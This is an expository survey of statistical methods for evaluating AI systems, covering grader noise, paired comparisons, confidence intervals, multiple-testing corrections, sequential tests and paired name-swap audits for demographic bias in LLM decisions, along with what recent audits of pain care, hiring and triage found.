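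Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 marks from nine AI graders. With one grader, the tests could reliably detect a difference between systems only if it was at least 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points, which is below that range. The panel included a deliberately weak grader, so better graders would disagree less. Asking graders which of two responses was better nearly removed the differences between them. However, whichever system came first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so testers should present each pair in both orders.

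Anand also found that, at first, 99.8% of repeat requests returned a cached (stored) copy of an earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly repeatable. The responses' ID numbers revealed the copying. Anyone measuring repeatability should turn off caching and check that each response is new.

### Errors that make a difference look real

Two systems tested on different inputs can appear to differ when they don't. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently models identified the rules and conditions in a written prompt. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 0.96 and MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 0.70, but they had mostly completed different prompts. On the two prompts that both completed, both scored a perfect 1. The gap in the averages is therefore not evidence that the models differ, though two prompts are too few to show that they are equally consistent.

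To compare two systems, testers should give both the same inputs and analyse the difference on each one. Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard input tends to lower both scores. Suppose each system has the variances in the worked example and runs once on each of the 200 inputs. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the difference in scores. If the systems' success probabilities across inputs have a correlation of 0.8, a paired analysis gives 2.8 points. A difference of 6 points is then statistically significant in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one.

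The usual formula for confidence intervals is unreliable on small test sets because it assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. If a system answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets gave worse results.

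For a single score on unrelated questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every true score is equally likely. For a score of 20 out of 20, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%. The main simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage because they draw the true scores from the distribution it assumes. In simulations with other distributions, it still generally did at least as well as the usual formula.

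Making many comparisons also produces false findings. Testers commonly call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. If a tester compares two versions of a system on each of 200 inputs and nothing has changed, this threshold allows up to ten false findings on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.00025. This makes even one false finding unlikely but causes testers to miss many real changes.

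The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. To keep it at or below 5%, the tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position)/m, and reports that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, so the tester reports three findings. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester would report only the first. The 5% limit on the false discovery rate holds if the tests are independent, and for some common kinds of dependence.

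Either correction increases the number of runs needed per input. If an input passes all five runs on the old version and fails all five on the new one, the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, is 0.008. When 200 inputs are tested, that result does not pass Bonferroni, and it passes Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 32 inputs have results this extreme. With ten runs on each version, the same reversal has a p-value of about 0.00001, which passes both.

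### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will report too many differences. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false finding is eventually certain. The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs in advance, but this wastes money when a system is obviously failing.

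Anytime-valid tests allow a check after every run. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, explain them as a series of bets. Suppose a developer says that a system succeeds at least 90% of the time, and a tester suspects that the true figure is 70%. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. After each run, the tester multiplies it by the probability of the result at 70%, divided by its probability at 90%:

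- A success multiplies the money by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

A tester can check a developer's claim of at least 90% success by betting against it, with the tester's money multiplied by about 0.78 after each success and by 3 after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the tester can't expect to make money. If the rate is higher, the tester can expect to lose money. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most one in 20, so the tester can stop and reject the claim as soon as it does. Four failures in the first nine runs would be enough, since they bring the money to about 23 times the starting amount.

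The researchers use this idea to search for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, using earlier results to choose the next inputs. They tried it on a system that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category, and the search program learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations with a known flaw, a tester who already knew where to look typically needed only 15 to 25 results to confirm it. Less capable searches often let the flawed system pass, so the strength of a pass as evidence depends on the quality of the search.

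*CELEUS* (2026) produces confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester stops testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian alternative that stops once the interval is narrow enough, regardless of the score. The Bayesian method's results may be invalid if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence the choice of inputs.

### A ranking that failed most of its own checks

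Sarkar's study is a rare audit of a finished ranking. It ranked eight variants of open models by how closely each one's lists of a prompt's rules and conditions agreed across two to five runs. Average agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, but the ranking was based on only 22 prompts, and the top-ranked model completed only three of them.

Sarkar's ranking can identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of prompts, Sarkar drew about 10,000 new sets at random from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each set. The last-placed model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed last in 99% of the sets, and the seventh-placed model kept its place in 86%. Each of the top two kept its place in 68%, and the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%. This is a strict test, because moving by one place counts as a change.

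The results also depended on a choice that Sarkar had not originally recorded. Some models had processed the same prompt in more than one round of testing, and Sarkar kept the results from the round with the larger time budget. Keeping those from the earliest round instead changed the figures for four of the eight models and cut the share of model–prompt pairs with perfect agreement from 27.6% to 20.5%. Sarkar did not correct for the 28 possible comparisons between the eight models and advises against reading the table as a full ranking.

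Consistency was again a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3, but it found only 84% of the rules and conditions marked in the prompts, while Ministral 3 found 94%. Sarkar also withdrew an earlier finding that models from two companies were inaccessible, because the testing software had a 60-second timeout that may have cut off slow responses.

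About ten weeks after the tests, Sarkar found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, including the two ranked highest. Nobody could repeat the full study through that provider, even with the original prompts and code. Sarkar could still recheck much of the analysis because 293 of the original outputs had been saved.

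## Detecting bias by changing one personal detail and re-running

To check whether an AI system treats people differently because of who they are, testers can give it the same case twice with one personal detail changed, such as a name, and compare the decisions. This is called a paired swap test, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. A system that gives inconsistent decisions on identical inputs would produce some flips even without bias, so testers also measure the instability floor, which is the share of identical pairs that get different decisions. The flip rate is a poor detector of bias even when compared with this floor, and counting which way the decisions changed works much better.

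### From house-hunters to prompts

The method is much older than language models. According to Oh and Yinger, scholars and community groups first ran paired tests of housing markets in the 1950s. Ross describes the usual procedure in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*. Two testers, one white and one from a minority group, are similar in age and appearance and claim the same income and family status. They ask separately about the same home, and a third party later compares how the agent treated them.

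In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, to which they randomly assigned African-American-sounding or White-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. Because the names were assigned randomly, the gap is unlikely to come from differences in qualifications.

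Housing researchers had to deal with noise long before AI testers did. As *Defining Housing Discrimination* points out, somebody may rent the flat between the two testers' visits. Researchers therefore report two figures. Gross adverse treatment is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. Net adverse treatment is that share minus the share in which the minority tester did better. In a 1989 US study in which Black and white testers asked whether a rental home was available, the gross figure was 17.2% and the net figure was 5.5%.

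The gross figure is usually too high because it includes differences due to chance. The net figure can be too low because it subtracts some discrimination as if it were due to chance. Ross gives the example of an agent who doesn't show a white client a home in a minority neighbourhood because the client is white.

A three-person "sandwich test" avoids the problem by adding a second white tester. Race can't explain a difference in how the two white testers are treated, so that difference measures the noise directly. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describes a trial of such tests in two US metropolitan areas. The instability floor is the same measurement for an AI system, and it costs much less because nobody has to visit a letting agent.

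### Running the test on an AI system

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used this method. The researchers wrote a case about a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the side and blood in the urine, and changed only the line describing the patient to cover eight combinations of race and sex. They ran each version five times, asking for a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a class of painkiller, and compared each answer with the one for a White man.

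In another version of the test, the researchers replaced the description with a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. Names are more realistic than labels, but they can also suggest age or social class, and a single name may have an effect of its own. The researchers therefore used two names for each group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) applies name swaps to hiring, lending and medical triage, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) to résumé screening.

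Changing a personal detail also changes the words in the prompt, and a model may react to unfamiliar wording regardless of its meaning. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes two controls for this, one that adds the patient's eye colour and one that adds an invented nationality. If these change decisions as often as race does, the tester has no good evidence that race matters.

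Some differences are also medically reasonable. Bellibatlu and colleagues list these before the test, so that no one can call a difference reasonable afterwards just to excuse an awkward result. For instance, they accept an earlier follow-up appointment for a patient with limited English.

### How often a clinical agent contradicts itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much an AI agent's decisions vary when its input stays the same. The agent handles a patient from triage to discharge paperwork. The researchers wrote 16 synthetic cases and ran each ten times with identical text, including the patient's description. They looked at six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid.

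Ten runs of a case make 45 pairs. If the answer is "admit" in seven runs and "don't admit" in three, the answers differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs, or 47%. Over all cases and decisions, the main model's answers differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, which gives a floor of 8.7%, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 11.7%.

Few of the individual decisions were close to that average. The floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for caution, so the model may have interpreted an unclear question differently each time. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

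The researchers repeated the test on five more models. They also tried temperature zero where they could set it, and took the majority decision from groups of five runs:

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature zero | Floor with majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | 8.7% | Not tested | 5.3% |
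| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |

Two models of nearly the same size had the highest and lowest floors, so a floor measured on one system doesn't reliably predict another's. The comparison is rough because the models ran at different default settings, which the researchers could not see or set for the two Claude models.

Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Outputs from gpt-oss-20b, which they accessed over the internet, still differed in 2.3% of pairs. This fits the earlier evidence about servers and rounding.

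Majority voting lowered the main model's floor by 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when single runs strongly favour one answer, but when single runs split evenly, the majority votes do too. Voting also changes the system under test, so a hospital whose agent runs once per patient still needs the single-run floor.

Sixteen cases is a small sample, and an earlier measurement with only four misled the researchers by giving a floor of 13.6% and making two of the six decisions look perfectly stable.

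They also ran a small pilot of the swap test, with four cases and one run per version. Switching the patient from the reference description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but running the identical description again changed 5 of 24. The researchers later found that the reference runs had used a differently worded prompt for the prescribing step, which made those decisions unusable for either comparison. They draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

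### Why bias barely raises the flip rate

Suppose that the system says "yes" with probability p for one version of a case and q for the other. In two independent runs, one of each version, the decisions differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. The expected flip rate is therefore

d = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the tester runs the first version twice, the decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor for that version. The floor for the second is 2q(1 − q), so the average of the two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves

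d − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

The expected flip rate equals the average floor plus (p − q)², the square of the difference in probability. If the personal detail makes no difference, p = q and the flip rate equals the floor. Squaring shrinks any real difference, so a gap of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate (0.1² = 0.01).

Take a lender's system that approves an application 30% of the time under one name and 40% under another. In a second example, the figures are 60% and 70%:

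| | 30% against 40% | 60% against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for the first name | 42% | 48% |
| Floor for the second name | 48% | 42% |
| Average floor | 45% | 45% |
| Flip rate | 46% | 46% |

In both examples, applications with the second name get ten more approvals per hundred, but the flip rate is only one point above the average floor. Most testers would attribute that one-point difference to chance.

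Measuring the floor on only one version can be even more misleading. In the second example, a tester who uses only the first name gets a floor of 48%, which is higher than the flip rate of 46%, so changing the name seems to make the system more consistent even though it favours the second name. In the first example, the same shortcut gives a floor of 42% and makes the excess look like four points instead of one.

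A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, although some auditors treat it as such. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that demographic swaps changed at most 4.7% of decisions in each of ten fields, below its noise baseline of 5%, and concludes that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective. But a system that rejected 1% of applicants from one group and 3% from another would have a flip rate of about 3.9%, so it would also pass this check.

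### Matching the random seeds

The formula assumes the two runs in a pair are independent, which may not hold if they use the same random seed. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 decides each application, and the system approves if the number is below the approval probability. If two versions of an application have approval probabilities of 30% and 40% and share the same number, they get different decisions only when it falls between 0.3 and 0.4. The flip rate is then 10%, while the formula gives 46%.

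In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the researchers used the same seed for both versions of a case where the service allowed it. This can make a real effect easier to see, but the floor (the flip rate when the same prompt is repeated) has to come from runs with different seeds, because repeating a prompt with the same seed mostly repeats the answer. Comparing a shared-seed flip rate of 10% with a different-seed floor of 45% would be meaningless, so the researchers also calculated flip rates from pairs with different seeds.

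### Testing which way the decisions changed

The flip rate counts changes from approval to refusal and from refusal to approval together. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend counting the two separately and applying the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

Suppose a tester gives a lending system 400 different applications, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The decision is the same in 360 pairs. In 28 pairs only the man gets the loan, and in 12 only the woman does. If the name has no effect, each changed pair is equally likely to go either way, so the 40 changes should behave like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12, in either direction, is

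p-value = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 12)] / 2^40 ≈ 0.017.

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is evidence that the system favours men. The estimated effect is (28 − 12)/400, or four percentage points, calculated the same way as the net figure in housing studies. A 20 to 20 split would have given the same 10% flip rate but no evidence that either group did better overall.

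The McNemar test doesn't need a separate measurement of the floor, because random changes add equally to both counts on average, however unstable the system is. Detecting the same effect in a noisier system does take more cases. The test needs only one run of each version per case, as long as the cases are independent.

The McNemar test can need far fewer pairs than the flip rate. If every application had a 30% chance of approval in one version and 40% in the other, about 400 pairs would give the test a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the one-point rise in the flip rate equally reliably would take about 20,000 pairs, even if the tester already knew the floor exactly.

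*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses the same idea to study AI graders that look for bias in text. It tests whether typing errors and other noise more often cause graders to start reporting bias than to stop reporting it.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses a sign-flip test for numerical results, such as pain ratings. The test averages the differences between two versions within each case, then randomly reverses the signs of these averages many times. If few of these reversals give an overall difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test also handles repeated runs correctly, since each case counts once however many times the tester ran it.

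More runs can't make up for too few cases in this test. With six cases there are only 2^6 = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The researchers compared seven patient descriptions with the description of a White man, so no result from six cases could remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They therefore based their main conclusions on another 50 cases.

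### Effects that cancel out

The McNemar test can miss bias that goes in different directions in different cases. A hiring system might favour men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs by the same amount. If the test included equal numbers of applications for each job, the changes in the system's decisions would cancel out and the test would probably find no bias, even though the system treated applicants differently because of their sex in every case.

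Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using decision probabilities from their main model. In one set of simulations, the personal detail raised the chance of "yes" by ten points in every case. In another, it raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. The table gives the share of simulated audits in which the McNemar test found a significant difference:

| Number of cases | No effect | Same direction in every case | Opposite directions |
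|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the effect when decisions flipped in one direction and almost never when they flipped in both, although the flip rates were nearly the same (12.2% and 11.7%). An audit of 16 cases would have missed both effects.

If testers suspect that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of case, they can group the cases beforehand and test each group separately. In the hiring example, separate tests for engineering and nursing would show the two effects. Choosing the groups after seeing the results would make false findings more likely.

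Testers who don't know how to group the cases can run each version at least twice. For every case, they calculate how often the two versions disagree and subtract the average rate at which each disagrees with itself. By the formula above, the result averages out to (p − q)². Squares can't be negative, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. Small effects become very small when squared, so this again takes many cases.

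Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, prove a closely related result for job applications. If researchers send each employer at least two applications from each group, they can estimate how much discrimination varies between employers, even if the average discrimination is zero. In the experiments Kline and Walters reanalysed, most employers barely discriminated and a few discriminated heavily.

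### Finding bias in one particular case

An average over many cases doesn't show whether the system treated one applicant unfairly. To find out, the tester must run both versions of that application many times and compare the approval rates. Reliably telling a 30% approval rate from a 40% one takes about 400 runs of each version, but ten are enough to show a change from almost never approving to almost always approving.

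Kline and Walters faced the same problem in identifying individual employers. In one experiment, they estimate that at least 85% of the employers that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating, so up to 15% of accusations based on that pattern could be wrong. By their estimate, a regulator that sent ten applications to each employer could identify 7% to 10% of the discriminating employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Hundreds of applications would overwhelm an employer, but testers can run the same application any number of times through a model that keeps no memory between runs.

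Some systems return a probability with each decision, so the tester can directly compare the probabilities before and after the change, such as 30% and 40%. The probabilities can also show a leaning that isn't visible in the decisions. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found such a leaning in a commercial model that almost always declined to choose on ambiguous questions.

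*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses embeddings to compare the meanings of letters, advice and other free text. The researchers run the original and changed prompts repeatedly, then measure how similar the original prompt's outputs are to each other and to the changed prompt's outputs. Next, they repeatedly shuffle all the outputs into two random groups and redo the calculation. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. A small p-value shows that the personal detail changed the content, but a person still has to read the outputs to judge whether one group of people was treated worse.

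### A procedure for reporting swap tests

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend four steps for audits that report flip rates:

1. Run each version several times on the same cases, keeping everything within a version identical. Mix the versions in random order and record the time of each run.
2. Report the floor separately for each kind of decision.
3. Report each flip rate beside the floor for that decision, measured on both versions. Treat a flip rate within the floor as uninformative. Test the overall direction with the exact McNemar test, and make claims about single cases only from repeated runs.
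4. State the settings, and test with the ones that the deployed system uses.

Mixing the versions matters because server load or an unannounced model update could otherwise affect one version more than the other. The repeated runs in the first step are the main expense. The agent makes five model calls per case, so ten runs of one version over 16 cases took 800 calls. With the same 800 calls, a tester could run two versions of 80 cases once each. That is a better use of the money if the aim is to find a consistent bias for or against one group.

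The fourth step rules out switching to temperature zero just to remove the noise, because that also changes the decisions. If a decision depends on one token, approval probabilities of 30% and 40% would both become 0%, hiding the bias, while 45% and 55% would become 0% and 100%, exaggerating it.

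## What bias audits have found once noise is measured

Recent audits that allow for random variation have mostly found small average differences between groups, and several have found none that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Exceptions include an emergency-triage model that rated women's cases less urgent than identical men's cases about twice as often as the reverse. Audit results also depend on the model's settings, the order of the answers and how the prompt conveys race or sex.

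### Pain treatment

The pain study described earlier, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with four small open-weight models and six cases. The researchers then tested 24 configurations of 17 models. They also tested most of them on 50 clinician-written cases in which the model must decide whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. In both tests, they compared seven patient descriptions with a description of a White man.

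None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger test was significant with the false discovery rate limited to 5%, and only 25 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction. When the correction was applied separately within each group of seven comparisons, six differences were significant. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man, which is the opposite of the undertreatment documented in human care. The pain ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and the opioid offers by about 10 percentage points.

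The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the 50 clinician-written cases, Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose for the White man in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. The clinician who wrote the cases had recommended the low dose in all of them. Some of the variation across models may come from differences in serving software and prompt format.

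The study could still have missed some kinds of bias. The first test had only six cases, so it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. Many of the 50 later cases were also easy decisions. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. Bias may be more likely when the model is unsure.

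Effects in different cases could also have cancelled out. In comparisons between runs with different seeds, changing the patient's identity changed the answer more often than repeating the same prompt did, typically by half a percentage point. By the formula in the previous section, an excess of that size in a yes-or-no decision would be consistent with identity shifting the chance of a "yes" by about seven percentage points per case, in varying directions.

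A pilot version would have missed bias in pain ratings almost entirely. It included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. The researchers removed the score before the main tests.

### What a null result can rule out

An audit may find no difference because the difference is small or because the test is too imprecise to detect it. Conversely, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, points out that with more than 11,000 pairs of trials, even an effect too small to matter would be statistically significant. Auditors therefore need to report which effect sizes their data can detect and which they can rule out.

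The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would probably find. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection, it is

MDE = 2.8 × SE,

where SE is the standard error of the estimated difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time.

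An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports both calculations. The researchers took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and paired every application with 40 names associated with different races and sexes. Five recent models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers wanted to check an earlier report, from a benchmark on charitable aid, that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. They did not find this reversal, and none of the 36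 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers set their margins at the sizes of the published effects, which were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 positions in the ranking. These are the results for Black and White names in hiring:

| Test | Estimated difference | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Largest difference not ruled out | Margin |
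|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Ranking, 150 groups | 0.03 positions | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| Ranking, 750 groups | 0.008 positions | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

With 150 groups, the ranking test found no difference, but it could not rule out a difference more than twice as large as the margin. With 750 groups, it ruled out differences larger than 0.052 positions, and therefore an effect as large as the published one. Part of the improvement in precision came from a change in the statistical model. The researchers decided to add the extra groups after seeing the first result, although they fixed the margins before collecting the new data.

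The difference in ratings was also small enough to pass the equivalence test, although it was statistically significant (its ordinary 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero). There may therefore be a real preference for Black names, but it is probably smaller than the published one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin calculated from the data afterwards shows only which effects an equivalence test has excluded. If that margin is too wide to be useful, the result is inconclusive. In the pain study, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point, and 237 of the 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases were equivalent within a quarter of a point. For opioid offers, the margin had to be 16 percentage points to include every difference. The study therefore shows that average differences in pain ratings were small, but for some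 opioid comparisons it shows only that no difference was detected.

To check that its method could find bias, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also added artificial differences to the triage rankings. The method measured a difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval that included zero, so the method was unreliable for effects as small as the published ones. For rankings in lending and triage, the data could not rule out an effect of the published size. The intervals also leave out run-to-run variation, because the study did not repeat the runs.

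One of the researchers' own checks seemed to show bias because its schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. After a change in the wording of the instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.42 points lower than those with White names. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared scores for the same applications.

### Small differences in hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did find differences between candidates with distinctively Black and distinctively White names. The researchers matched 6,006 real job advertisements with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, and the two candidates in each pair differed only in name. Fourteen models decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

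GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. The study attributes the change to newer training methods, but GPT-3.5 is its only model from 2023, so the evidence for a general trend is weak.

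The researchers assumed that temperature zero made every decision repeatable and did not measure the instability floor. The gaps are unaffected, because the McNemar test they used doesn't need a floor, but nobody can tell how many individual decisions depended on the name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but the net gap was only 3 points.

Some of the null results above lean in the same direction as these results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, four of the five models gave slightly higher hiring ratings to Black names, and in the pain study all six differences that survived the narrower correction favoured Black patients. Recent models may have a slight tendency in this direction that only some tests are precise enough to detect. Even a small gap can matter. At a company screening 10,000 applicants from each group, a 3-percentage-point gap in interview rates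 would mean about 300 more interviews for one group.

Other audits with strict corrections have also found effects of a few percentage points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar tests with a Bonferroni correction and reports 52 biases of 1.5 to 6 points. The first pain test could not exclude differences of 20 points in opioid recommendations, so it would almost certainly have missed effects this small.

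### Emergency triage and missing noise baselines

The largest flip rates come from emergency triage. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records from a Boston hospital to make 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models assigned each case one of five urgency levels at temperature zero. The flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Young and Matthews counted any rate above 5% as more than random variation. They tested that assumption by repeating 500 cases on one model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose decision changed only 0.4% of the time.

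Another part of the study suggests that the 5% threshold was far too low for some of the other models. To see whether hiding the patient's identity reduced bias, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both versions of each case. This should have made the versions identical, so the flip rate in that test is effectively an instability floor. The last column below, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios, is the share of pairs in which the woman's case was rated less urgent minus the share in which the man's was.

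| Model | Flip rate with sex and name changed | Flip rate with identity removed | Net difference against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |

DeepSeek showed bias against women, even though its flip rate was almost the same with and without a change of sex. When its decisions for a man and a woman differed, the woman got the less urgent one about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, the split was 91 to 10. The split was even when the patient's identity was removed, as expected from random variation. The missing noise baseline makes the flip rates misleading, but random variation doesn't explain the bias.

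Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, and Young and Matthews describe its slight tendency to rate men's cases as less urgent as small relative to that rate. As a share of all pairs, however, this tendency was about as large as Gemini's in the other direction. Random flips add to both sides and push their ratio towards one, so the net difference is a better way to compare models with different amounts of noise. (A floor of 63.5% at temperature zero is so high that the service may have ignored the setting.)

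Gemini's low noise floor means that most of its flips came from changing the sex and name, but they went in both directions. In follow-up tests, changing only the sex altered 19.2% of its decisions, and changing only the name to another of the same sex and race altered 18.5%. Changing both altered only 11.7%, and the researchers suggest that the model's decisions are steadier when the name matches the sex. But they ran the follow-up tests through a different company's servers and compared the results with the original decisions, so the change of servers could have caused many of the extra flips.

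A common check on group fairness would have missed DeepSeek's bias, because within each urgency level the model assigned, the shares of women and men who had been admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Combinations of race, sex and income

A model can treat women and Black people fairly on average but treat Black women unfairly, so some audits test combinations of traits. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) made 12 versions of each emergency case, covering two sexes and six racial groups. According to Young and Matthews's summary, language models were more robust than conventional machine-learning systems but favoured some groups in particular clinical situations.

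In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on questions combining race with income or with sex. The questions came from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In some questions the text identifies the right person, while in others it gives too little information and the correct answer is "unknown".

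When the text gave the answer, the models were more accurate on questions about race and income if the answer fitted a stereotype, but on questions about race and sex, five of the six were more accurate if it went against one. The same models can therefore appear biased in different directions depending on the task. When the text gave too little information, the models mostly answered "unknown" correctly, so there were few other answers to check for bias. Across repeated runs, some models gave the same answers, including stereotyped ones, more consistently than others.

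### Different ways of conveying race and sex

Both hiring audits conveyed race through names alone. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether other cues would give the same result. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They conveyed the user's race through a name, an explicit label, a previous conversation or African American dialect, and the user's sex through the first three of these cues.

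In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue to race and White users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Results for sex also reversed in eight combinations. Differences between races were mostly small when the cue was a name or a previous conversation, and often larger when it was dialect or an explicit label.

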